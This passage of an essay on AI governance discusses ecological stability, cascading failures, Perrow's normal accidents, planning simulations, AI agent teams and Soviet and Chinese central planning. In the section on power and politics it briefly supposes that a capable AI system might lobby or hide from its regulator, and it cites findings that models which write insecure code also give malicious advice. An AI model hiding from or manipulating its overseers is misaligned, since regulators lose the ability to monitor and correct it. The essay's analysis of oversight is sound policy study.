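Yet complex ecosystems such as tropical forests and coral reefs are common, as Jacquet and colleagues (2016) note, so later ecologists looked for what May's random networks had left out. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) specified how the species in each linked pair affect each other. With σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, a random web becomes unstable at 40 species, but a web of predators and prey stays stable until about 300. When predators multiply they eat more prey, and the shortage of prey then reduces the number of predators, so each link counteracts disturbances. If the species in half the pairs help each other and those in the rest harm each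 other, the limit is about 15 species under the criterion in *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023).

Allesina and Tang also proved that a realistic food-web structure makes predator-prey webs less likely to be stable. Jacquet and colleagues analysed 116 real food webs and found no relationship between stability and the measures of complexity in May's condition.

May's condition describes a system that nobody manages, so people can use it to argue for regulation as easily as against it. A regulator could limit how strongly AI systems act on one another, or make each firm recover faster by itself. If every part recovered twice as fast, the limit on σ√(SC) would be 2 instead of 1, and the system in the first example could have 444 parts instead of 111. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) lists grouping the parts into modules among the changes that can break May's limit. In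 the simplest case, a regulator could split 200 parts into two unconnected groups of 100, each of which would be stable.

A regulator and a firm also resemble a predator and its prey, since violations lead to inspections and inspections reduce violations. But these are all analogies, and nobody has measured σ or C for AI. Firms can also choose their connections, unlike the species in May's model.

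### Cascades and accidents

Connections also let one failure cause another. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a power cut that causes an internet outage, which then causes further power cuts. If each failure causes R further failures on average, and R is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, including the first. That is two failures when R is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. When R is above 1, a single failure can spread through most of the system. If firms steadily connected more systems, a regulator who watched only the number of failures might see little change for years and then a sudden disaster.

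Kolt and colleagues think AI is particularly vulnerable to cascades because so many products share one underlying model. They cite evidence that models that misbehave in one way, such as writing insecure code, tend to misbehave in unrelated ways too, such as giving malicious advice. They also imagine AI running the water supply that cools AI data centres, so that a single failure could do far wider damage. AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks.

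The sociologist Charles Perrow asked who should be in charge when failures interact. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

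Perrow classified systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if a failure in one part spreads quickly to others, leaving little slack to intervene.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most factories: central or local control can work | Dams: central control |
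| **Complex interactions** | Universities: local discretion | Nuclear power stations: need both, which conflict |

Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for debate, and everyone has to carry out a rehearsed response at once. Interactively complex systems need local discretion because central managers cannot write procedures for combinations of faults they have not foreseen, so the people on the spot have to be free to investigate. A nuclear power station needs central control and local discretion at the same time, and Perrow thought no organisation could provide both. He therefore wanted to abandon nuclear power rather than look for better ways to manage it.

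Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations do manage both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power companies, which they called high-reliability organisations. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but when flying becomes intense, authority moves to whoever has the relevant expertise, regardless of rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to suspend flight operations if they see a danger. The psychologist Karl Weick explained that such an organisation first centralises its aims and assumptions through training, and can then trust its people to make decisions locally.

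Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-accidents in an organisation that had looked very reliable, and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

A single actor governing AI could try to work like an aircraft carrier, keeping the final say while letting experts make urgent decisions. But a carrier's crew practises the same operations thousands of times with familiar equipment, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. And if the experts were the companies' own staff or an AI system, the actor would be giving authority to the people or systems it was supposed to control.

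Perrow's dilemma is less severe if a regulator can loosen the coupling. American stock exchanges usually halt trading for fifteen minutes when the main share index falls by 7 per cent in a day, which gives people time to find out what is happening. A rule that made AI agents pause before large transfers of money would serve the same purpose. AI that drafts letters is already loosely coupled, so it does not need the same arrangements as AI that runs a power grid.

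### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues want regulators who can act early and on a large scale, and who keep adapting. If interim results from a safety test suggest that a model has a dangerous ability, officials may need to tighten standards before the final report. Kolt and colleagues argue that the harm from a spreading failure multiplies while officials wait, whereas the costs of early intervention often grow only at a steady rate. If the harm doubles every month, it grows 64-fold during a six-month study. An extra safeguard that costs a firm £1 million a month would cost £6 million over the same period.

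The comparison holds only if the danger spreads in this way, and Kolt and colleagues leave it to later work to determine where it does. The harm from stopping a useful product can also multiply, for instance if other firms have built their own products on it.

A regulator acting on a large scale has to reach everyone who uses a faulty system. Kolt and colleagues think human inspectors may be too slow to respond to a flaw in a popular stock-trading tool, so automated oversight may be necessary despite its risks. They also note that officials can adapt the European Union's AI Act by adding systems to its list of high-risk AI, but that the Act does not make clear what evidence officials would need. They think this vagueness may be an advantage because nobody can write rules for every contingency. It also gives officials wide discretion, which is dangerous if nobody can correct them.

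These recommendations call for a capable regulator, but they do not settle how many regulators there should be. A world body that could suspend a trading tool everywhere would qualify, and so would fifty national agencies that shared test results and had agreed in advance to act together. Neither arrangement would qualify if it acted too slowly, whether because the agencies waited for one another or because the world body took a year to review a report.

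LaForge and colleagues ask for transnational authority unimpeded by national borders, but also for safeguards against rapid concentrations of power. They warn that overly centralised models of AI research could prevent corrective feedback. They suggest a Global AI Observatory, which could be a network of regional offices instead of a single institution, to assess risks and keep a database of incidents. Engineering X's *Regulation fit for complexity* suggests combining a regulatory authority that sets the direction with devolved arrangements, a form of polycentric governance.

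The editorial *AI and resilience* (2026) argues more firmly that resilience "cannot be designed from a single vantage point". It attributes this idea to *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler, 2025), which makes a conceptual case for institutions built around information flows and feedback. But a single authority can consult people with many points of view before it decides, so the editorial's argument is more about whose knowledge goes into a decision than about who has the final say.

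### How firms adapt to the rules

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, calls control over AI in society "partial, provisional, and often illusory", because firms reorganise around any rule. He imagines a regulator that requires bias audits for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring. Firms respond by splitting one system into several components, each below the regulatory threshold. Auditors examine the components separately, but the discrimination comes from their combined effect.

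For example, suppose auditors approve any component that lets women through at 80 per cent or more of the rate for men. Three successive filters at 85 per cent would each be approved, but together they would let women through at only 61 per cent of the rate for men.

Paz (2025) offers this scenario as an illustration in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*. His data come from research into why engineering students drop out of one Argentine university. He found that when the curriculum is rigid, a temporary disruption such as a teachers' strike can lead students to drop out permanently. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether his methods work for AI, and that he may overrate them because he developed them.

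In the same paper he writes that "the promise of control is false", but his remedies depend on regulators having some control. He wants them to map how AI systems connect, simulate how firms will respond to a rule, and revise the rule when it fails. A regulator who checked the whole hiring process would find the 61 per cent. The scenario is therefore better evidence against auditing components one by one than against control from above.

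Paz also says that no single regulator has the authority, data or expertise to carry out his programme. This may be true of existing agencies, but a new one could have wider powers and a larger staff.

### Steering a chaotic system

A controller can sometimes stabilize a system whose distant future nobody can predict. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). A chaotic system repeatedly comes close to states or cycles that it would stay in if nothing disturbed it. The controller waits until the system is near one of these, then holds it there with small adjustments.

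Suppose a rule replaces each value x with 3.9x(1 − x). Repeatedly applying it produces chaotic values from almost any starting point between 0 and 1. A starting value of 0.7436 stays the same, but this equilibrium is unstable because each step makes a small deviation from it 1.9 times as large and reverses its direction.

Suppose the controller can change the 3.9 by at most 0.05, a little over 1 per cent. It does nothing until x comes within 0.005 of the balance point, which may take a hundred steps or more. If x is then 0.004 too high and the controller does not intervene, the next value will be 0.0077 too low. If the controller raises 3.9 to 3.94 for that step, the next value will be only 0.0001 too low. Further small adjustments keep x near the balance point, and the controller never has to forecast more than one step ahead. In the same year, Ditto, Rauseo and Spano used the method to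 steady a metal ribbon that was moving chaotically in a magnetic field.

The method shows that some unpredictable systems can be controlled, but it gives much less reason to think that anyone could steady the development of AI. The controller needs prompt, accurate readings and has to know what its adjustments will do near the balance point. It can hold the system only in a state or cycle that the system already has. The ribbon repeatedly returned to nearly the same position, but a society that has adopted a new AI system may never return to its earlier state.

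### A theorem about all possible programs

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) used the theory of computation to ask whether a checker could examine any program and decide whether running it would harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could take any harmless program and add an instruction to do harm once it finished. The combined program would do harm if and only if the original finished, so the checker could also tell whether any program would ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

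The result rules out a checker that gives a correct yes or no for every possible program. A regulator needs answers only for the programs that developers want to run, and can refuse permission when it cannot get an answer. A program that only prints one word will obviously finish. Engineers have also proved much harder properties of particular programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system.

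Nobody has proved that today's large AI models are safe, and nobody knows how to define harm to people precisely enough to prove that a model will never cause it. These are serious obstacles, but they do not follow from Turing's theorem. The theorem also applies to any number of regulators, so dividing the work among fifty agencies would not avoid its limits.

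## Experiments with people, simulated economies and teams of AI agents

Researchers can test parts of the case against central control by putting someone in charge of an artificial world. Psychologists began asking volunteers to run simulated towns and countries in the 1970s, and researchers have recently given similar jobs to AI systems. These worlds are far simpler than AI and the society that uses it, but the experimenter knows exactly how they work and can therefore tell whether a bad outcome came from a bad decision or from chance.

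### Mayors of a simulated town

In the best-known of these studies, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues gave 48 people, one at a time, near-dictatorial powers as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with about 2,000 linked variables. The town owned a watch factory and had a bank, shops, restaurants and medical practices. Each mayor controlled spending and made the main decisions for ten simulated years. According to *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a blogger's summary of Dörner's book *The Logic of Failure*, many of the mayors ruined the town, with high unemployment, failing businesses and unhappy citizens, while others did much better.

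Dörner traced the failures to habits of thought. The weaker mayors acted before learning how things were connected, seldom checked whether a decision had worked, and jumped from one problem to the next. Participants in his simulations also neglected side effects. In Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa, they improved medical care and the food supply, and the population grew until there was not enough to eat.

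Some mayors kept Lohhausen prosperous, so the study does not rule out one person controlling such a system. It suggests that control depends heavily on who has the job, and the right person is hard to pick. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, notes that intelligence test scores correlated only weakly with performance in Lohhausen, though later studies of other simulations found clearer correlations when they measured performance more reliably.

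Experience did not prevent failure either. In one experiment that Funke reviews, advisers with about ten years' work in developing countries ran a simulated country, and so did postgraduates who had just begun their first mission. The advisers tried a wider range of actions and were more willing to make decisions, but they kept to standard strategies when conditions changed. In both groups, starvation had drastically reduced the population after 20 simulated years. Funke leaves open whether the advisers had learned little from their work or the simulation did not capture what they knew.

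Other experiments measured understanding and control separately. Funke and Müller let some participants intervene in an unfamiliar system while others only watched someone else do it. Those who watched drew better diagrams of causes and effects, but those who had intervened were better at steering the system. Funke also found that people controlled a system less well the more it changed by itself, although they worked out its structure equally well. A regulator who studied AI closely from outside might therefore understand it better than its developers but still be worse at controlling it.

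### The beer game

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) examined the effect of delays using the Beer Distribution Game, a role-playing exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain. The beer takes several weeks to arrive. Keeping a case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1 a week. The players want to keep the team's total cost low but may not talk to one another. Only the retailer sees customer demand, which rises from four cases a week to eight in week five and then stays there.

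Sterman collected 48 games played by students and executives and kept the 11 with accurate enough records. These games had 44 players, whose teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information. Players first ran out of beer and then had far too much. The factory's orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, although customers never wanted more than eight. Researchers call this increase in order swings along a supply chain the bullwhip effect.

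The players' main error was to overlook most of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who keeps ordering meals until the first one arrives. When he fitted a formula to the players' orders, he found that on average they took account of only 34 per cent of the beer still on its way.

Suppose a player is 12 cases short, deliveries take four weeks, and she tries to make up the whole shortage every week. If she counts everything already on order, she orders 12 extra cases once. If she counts none of it, she orders 12 in each of the four weeks and ends up with 48. If she counts 34 per cent, she orders about 29 in total. A long delay causes the same overcorrection in the equations of control theory.

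Most players blamed outside events for the swings, even though demand had changed only once. A regulator that kept tightening and loosening its rules in response to late reports might likewise blame developers for swings it had caused.

Sterman had found errors similar to those in the beer game in an earlier experiment, in which each player made all the investment decisions for a simulated economy. These players also produced large cycles, underestimated delays and ignored what they had already ordered. This weakens the argument, which an advocate of central control could make, that the four players in the beer game needed a coordinator who could see every warehouse.

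Missing information only partly explains the swings. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of demand was, and the swings persisted. Letting players see one another's stocks reduced the swings but did not end them.

### Fires and late reports

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer asked people to act as fire chiefs who send units to a simulated forest fire. Participants coped with delays they could see, such as the time a unit took to drive to the fire, because they quickly learned to send many units fast. They had considerable trouble when units were slow to act on an order or to report back. Brehmer suggests that people have to infer these hidden delays.

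Brehmer and Nählinder, in *Achieving what cannot be done*, tested how precisely people match the number of firefighting units they send to the number a fire needs. Ten students each fought 28 simulated fires with eight units. One unit could put out a nearby fire, but a distant fire needed four because it would have spread by the time they arrived. On average, the students sent 3.2 units to nearby fires and 4.2 to distant ones. They lost one square of forest to each nearby fire, the minimum possible, and 5.7 squares to each distant fire, where the right orders from the base would have kept the loss to four.

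The students had also moved almost all their units outwards before any fire broke out. In a second experiment, with 40 students, those who could not move units out early no longer distinguished between fires that needed one unit and fires that needed four. Brehmer and Nählinder conclude that people do not learn such delays, and position units early to avoid having to.

An AI regulator could do something similar by preparing inspectors and emergency powers in advance and then responding to every warning more forcefully than seemed necessary. This would work without an accurate model of how fast a danger grows. However, the students lost little by sending two units too many, whereas a regulator that suspended a harmless medical system could hurt the patients who relied on it.

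### Whether practice and decision aids help

Dörner's team trained some of Lohhausen's mayors in strategy and tactics before they took office. The trained mayors thought the training had helped them, but they ran the town no better than the untrained ones.

Practicing the task itself works better. Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly when they repeated the beer game, although Sterman and others had doubted that people could learn to handle such systems. Funke describes an experiment in which people regulated the temperature of an artificial system over 1,200 steps. Longer feedback delays made control worse, and warning people about the delay did not help, but even those with the longest delay eventually learned to control the system. But someone who governs advanced AI cannot start over after a mistake, and the system would change while they were learning.

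A diagram of how the variables affect one another also helped people who ran a simulated clothing business for 15 months. In a different simulation, such a diagram made no difference at first, but people who had seen it did better when they moved on to a modified version of the system. Drawing one requires knowing how the system works, and a regulator of AI would often lack that knowledge.

Adding people has mixed effects. Funke cites one study in which pairs outperformed individuals and another in which groups of three were no better than individuals at control. Groups managing a simulated AIDS epidemic were good at finding relevant information and proposed more measures, but struggled to agree on a goal and choose among their proposals.

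Following a rule offered some of the largest possible gains. When Sterman replaced each player with the formula he had fitted to that player's own orders, costs fell by about 5 per cent, because the formula set orders the same way every week. His benchmark rule, which counted all the beer ordered but not yet delivered, would have saved about nine-tenths of the cost. A computer can follow such a rule without forgetting anything, so an AI system might avoid the mistake that added most to human players' costs.

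### Language models as managers

In several recent studies, language models have played the roles in the beer game. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated Croson and Donohue's comparison, with models playing 11 groups of managers over 48 simulated weeks, with and without shared stock information. As its title indicates, the models could predict effects that researchers had found in people, but their answers were distributed differently from people's.

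Researchers use models partly to imitate people. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that experimenters cannot reliably measure or control how a human player thinks, and proposes using language models as players they can control. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) varies its managers' attitudes to risk, from cautious to risk-seeking. If a model told to take risks orders too much, the result is weak evidence about how an AI that was trying to do well would manage a supply chain.

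Swings alone do not prove that a model shares the human bias either. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of biases in models that manage stock, notes that even textbook behaviour can cause the bullwhip effect. For example, a shop that orders once a month to save on deliveries sends its supplier one large order and then nothing for weeks. To detect the human error, a researcher has to estimate how much of the pipeline a model counts, as Sterman did for his players.

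Unlike simple formulas, language models can also be inconsistent. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that their decisions can vary between runs even when demand and stocks are identical, and studies the "agent-driven bullwhip" that this can cause. One good trial is therefore poor evidence that a model is ready to manage anything, and a government that relied on such a model could not be sure of getting the same decision from the same information.

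Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, has language models run a simulated vending-machine business. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, sometimes because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Players in the beer game make a similar mistake when they overlook orders that haven't arrived yet, though the cause may be different. The models tested were from early 2025, and current ones are much more capable.

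### A planner against a market

The socialist calculation debate compared planners with markets mostly by argument, but a simulation can test both on the same economy. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) does this with artificial economies of 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms.

The planner relies on a production matrix, a table that shows how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every other good. Suppose a unit of electricity takes 0.2 units of coal, and a unit of coal takes 0.5 units of electricity. If households want 90 units of electricity, power stations have to generate 100. They burn 20 units of coal to do so, and mining that coal uses the other 10 units of electricity. The planner solves 150 such equations together, using a slightly inaccurate estimate of demand, and then gives essential goods priority.

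In the market, firms produce more when they expect higher profits, and prices rise where goods are short. An augmented market, which Fernández Salguero calls a meta-market, has smoother prices and more protection against shortages. A scoring program combines eleven kinds of harm into a single loss, where lower is better. The harms include unmet demand, inequality, corruption and rights violations.

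| Simulated economies | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in the main comparison | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| Five held back as a check | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| One hundred more, with a wider range of shocks | 0.1332 | 0.3326 | 0.2870 |

The planner had the lowest loss in every economy. A program searched for shocks that would make the planner do worse than the augmented market and found none.

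Fernández Salguero nevertheless writes that the benchmark "does not establish the empirical superiority of planning", because several features of the program favour the planner. Only the planner uses the production matrix. The market's firms never buy inputs from one another. This spares them some difficulties but also prevents them from coordinating when a supplier becomes a bottleneck.

The program also places each firm in a sector at random. With 140 firms and 150 sectors, about 59 sectors are expected to have no firm, and a representative economy had 61, or 40.7 per cent. These sectors receive only small amounts of informal and emergency supply. Firms cannot move into them, however profitable they are, so the simulation leaves out the main way a real market would end such shortages.

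The simulation fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, which rules out one of the main dangers of central authority. The search for damaging shocks therefore could never find one that led the planner to censor reports or force people to work.

The scoring also wrongly treats everything the planner produces as available to households. If the planner in the electricity example generated only 95 units, the program would record the demand for 90 as met, even though the mines would use nearly 10 of them and households would go short.

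The planner also tries to supply at least 94 per cent of the demand for essential goods, and the scoring tends to weight shortages of those goods more heavily. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent for the market and 67 per cent for the augmented market. The market had no emergency purchasing or rationing. Fernández Salguero therefore takes the result as evidence for a rule that puts essential goods first, which a market economy could also adopt.

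These objections also apply to the hundred extra economies, because the same program generated them with the same biases. The simulation does not test Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge, because the program gives the planner the true production matrix and averages of hidden local information. The planner's estimates of demand were off by only 3.3 per cent on average.

Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer test in which planners and firms have the same technology and must discover the information they need. He would also test different combinations of features, such as emergency reserves and legal limits on power, to find out which produce the good results. His simulation is more useful as a first version of that test than as evidence for either side.

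### Teams of AI agents

AI agents, which work through tasks step by step with tools such as web search, allow a more even comparison. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks and computing budget to single agents and several kinds of team. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results. Members of a decentralised team discuss the task until they agree. Agents in an independent team work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.

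They ran 260 combinations of model, team and task. The table gives the single agent's success rate and how much better or worse each kind of team did, as a percentage of that rate.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
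| Repairing software | 52% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On a sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands into a computer, independent agents did 1.7 per cent better than a single agent, and centralised teams did 19.2 per cent worse. Averaged over all the tasks and teams, the difference between teams and single agents was almost zero.

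Financial analysis suits a team because agents can work on its parts separately. One agent can read a company's official filings while another studies news about regulation, and a coordinator can combine what they find. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the last. A single agent made a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so it used much of its budget on messages.

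AI governance includes work that is easy to divide, such as checking a hundred models for known dangers, and work that is not, such as handling an emergency in which each discovery changes the next step. A single actor could work like the lone agent, which does everything itself, or like the centralised team, which delegates. Delegation nearly doubled the success rate in financial analysis but halved it in Minecraft.

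Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. In office work, however, decentralised teams did better than a single agent that succeeded 63 per cent of the time. A statistical model based on such patterns correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models might gain less from teamwork on these tasks, though people will also give them harder ones.

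The study found that, compared with a single agent, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents, 7.8 in decentralised teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. A coordinator that checks the other agents' work before using it could plausibly stop many mistakes.

However, these numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, judging by the text that the agents produced. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The share of tasks that failed increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams, error growth had no statistically significant effect on performance. The independent teams also had no checking, whereas national regulators that compared their findings would be more like the decentralised teams, which did better than the centralised ones on three of the five tasks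 in the table.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studies the size of AI agent teams that build web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The amount of text each agent had to process fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. The total for the whole team kept growing with its size, so eight agents could still cost more to run than four. The result concerns efficiency and does not show that a team of eight builds the best applications.

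### Power, politics and scale

These experiments are good at exposing errors such as the neglected pipeline, and at showing that the best arrangement depends on the task. They are much weaker as tests of government, because the things being managed, such as beer supplies and forest fires, cannot lobby the person in charge or hide from them. AI companies could do both to a regulator, and a capable AI system might too.

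Fernández Salguero's program includes a small test of dishonesty, which compares honest reports of 1,500 simulated needs with reports that exaggerate them by 15 to 140 per cent. Exaggeration brought no advantage, and an audit detected 91 per cent of it. But he chose penalties that rise steeply with the size of the lie, and he gave the auditor separate information about each need. Nobody in the simulation could bribe the auditor, agree on a false story with others or persuade politicians to abolish the audit.

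The experimenter usually also decides what counts as success. Beer-game players try to cut costs, and the AI agents work on tasks with known success criteria. Such tests measure how well someone pursues a goal but reveal very little about whether they would notice that the goal was wrong. Lohhausen's mayors did have to decide what a thriving town was, but its citizens could not remove them for deciding badly.

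Low stakes may affect behaviour too. Players in Sterman's game bet $1 each. Funke describes an experiment in which people managed a simulated epidemic that the researcher called either influenza or smallpox. The equations were identical, but people who thought they were fighting smallpox were more involved and took longer to decide. A real emergency could make a ruler more careful, or so slow to decide that help arrives too late.

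Most of these worlds also don't allow anything new to appear. Fernández Salguero's economies penalize too little innovation, but nobody in them can invent a product or find a new way to make an existing one. A governor of AI would regularly face systems that did not exist when it wrote its rules.

Kim and colleagues' teams had at most four agents, whereas an authority over AI would deal with thousands of firms. Fernández Salguero ran the planner's basic equations for 2,600 sectors, and a computer solved them in less than a hundredth of a second, but that run left out the firms, the shocks and the collection of data. He expects the difficulties at that scale to come from poor data, security, legal review and human decisions, and hardly at all from the arithmetic.

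## States and agencies that tried to steer from the centre

The governments that planned real economies in the twentieth century depended on officials and managers who could lie to them, whereas the planner in Fernández Salguero's simulation worked with figures that nobody had much reason to falsify. The history of these governments also covers decades, so we can see how quickly they noticed their mistakes and whether they then acted.

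### Soviet targets and Glushkov's network

Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, drew up a balance of expected supplies and uses for each major good. If steel fell short, planners asked the mills for more or gave users less. But making more steel took more coal, and mining that coal took more steel. Officials working on paper could follow such a change through only a few rounds, so they usually set targets by adding a few per cent to last year's output. Ministries then divided the targets among their factories.

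This method penalised managers who did well. Suppose a factory can make 110 tonnes and has a target of 100. Its manager earns a bonus only if it meets the target. If she makes 110, her next target will be at least 110, and one broken machine will cost her the bonus. She is better off making 102, saying that the factory can do no more, and asking for more coal than it needs. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) and found such padding routine. Planners knew about it and raised targets to counter it, which gave managers another reason to hide what they could do.

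The targets were also subject to Goodhart's law. Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made absurdly heavy chandeliers because their output was measured in tonnes. Soviet economists could not easily expose such problems. According to Treml, in *Western Analysis and the Soviet Policymaking Process*, they could use only statistics that the authorities had published or approved, "no matter how distorted these data were".

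The mathematician Viktor Glushkov wanted to replace the paperwork of Soviet planning with a national computer network, known as OGAS from its Russian initials. According to Malinovsky's sympathetic account in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, the plan called for about 200 regional computer centres and 10,000 local ones, and would take 15 to 20 years and cost about 20 billion roubles. Glushkov warned the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, that it would be harder than the space and nuclear weapons programmes combined. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that the state would still plan the economy, but computer models would help it anticipate shortages and surpluses.

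Such a network could have traced the effects of a steel shortage through far more than a few rounds. It would have been less useful against false reports. Automatic stock counts might have exposed some of them, but where managers typed in their own figures, they could still have lied, and the false figures would have reached Moscow sooner.

Glushkov presented his case to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had promised to support him, according to the New East Digital Archive, but neither was in Moscow that day. The finance minister opposed the project, and the Politburo refused to create the powerful committee that Glushkov wanted in charge of it. A party leader in Kyiv then told him to concentrate on systems for individual factories.

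Writers disagree about why the plan failed. The Cosmos Institute blames its cost. Malinovsky thinks party leaders feared for their power, and recalls one of them boasting that he could raise a plant's efficiency by five per cent just by making a speech there. The historian Benjamin Peters, who used Soviet archives, blames competition among self-interested institutions. He contrasts this with the United States, where the state paid researchers to cooperate on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

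Glushkov's recollections support Peters. In 1982, shortly before his death, he described in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* how he obtained orders for nine ministries to base 600 factory systems on one standard design. Ministries that already had systems did not want to give them up, and some complied in name only. Only one ministry, which had started later than the others, adopted the design thoroughly. The Soviet leadership had formal authority over its ministries but could not get them to use the same software.

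The Soviet State Planning Committee rejected one of Glushkov's ideas because the Americans had nothing like it. He then persuaded a Swedish computer firm to adopt the idea and sent the firm's publicity to the committee, which hurried to catch up. Unlike the Soviet planners, a world authority would have no foreigners to copy.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China quickly and reorganise its farms into huge communes. By April 1959 he had seen a report that 25 million people in fifteen provinces were short of food. At a leaders' meeting in Lushan that July, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the campaign. Mao treated the letter as an attack, dismissed Peng and began a purge from which other officials learned to keep quiet.

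The harvest shrank that autumn, but the government's share of it rose by more than a quarter from the year before, according to *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). Deaths peaked in early 1960, and no systematic response began until that summer, a year after Lushan. The famine, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, ended in 1961, when the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside.

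Popper expected a dictator to learn of his mistakes late because people would be afraid to tell him. But Peng warned Mao while lower procurement could still have saved many lives. Most of the delay came after this warning, because Mao and his allies refused to believe it.

China's slow procurement system made the refusal deadlier. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside kept enough of the 1959 harvest to give each person about 2,300 calories a day, nearly three times what they estimate people needed to survive. The famine therefore depended on how unevenly the food was distributed. More people died in the regions that grew more food per head.

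Meng and colleagues' explanation is that the central government fixed each region's grain quota before the harvest. Officials often needed more than a year to verify how much a region had grown, so the government based quotas on harvests at least two years old. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food, and harvests are 20 per cent smaller in one year out of five. The government sets quotas that would give everyone the same amount on average, and does not change them when a harvest is smaller.

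| Tons of food (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Quota taken or received | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The country grows 336 tons in a bad year, enough to give each place 112 tons. But when harvests shrink by the same percentage everywhere, region A loses the most because it grows the most. Its quota stays the same, so it is left with less than it needs.

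Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths. The estimate is rough because they had to infer the government's production targets from earlier harvests. It leaves room for other causes, including the fervour of provincial leaders, to which another study attributes about 16 per cent of the deaths.

Local leaders understated harvests to keep grain and overstated them to win promotion. Fixed quotas served to reduce both incentives because they did not change with each new report. An AI regulator would similarly have to choose whether to adjust its limits whenever developers reported new results. If it did, developers would have a reason to shade their reports, and if it didn't, it could miss a sudden change. It could avoid this choice only by taking its own measurements.

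After the famine, China's leaders cut the share of grain they took, from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965, but otherwise left the procurement system largely unchanged. The smaller quotas gave farmers a buffer against poor harvests.

### The one-child policy

China's leaders took much longer to reverse the one-child policy. In an open letter in September 1980, the Communist Party asked its members to have only one child and said that a different policy would be possible in thirty years. The party announced on 29 October 2015 that all couples would be allowed to have two children, and the change took effect on 1 January 2016.

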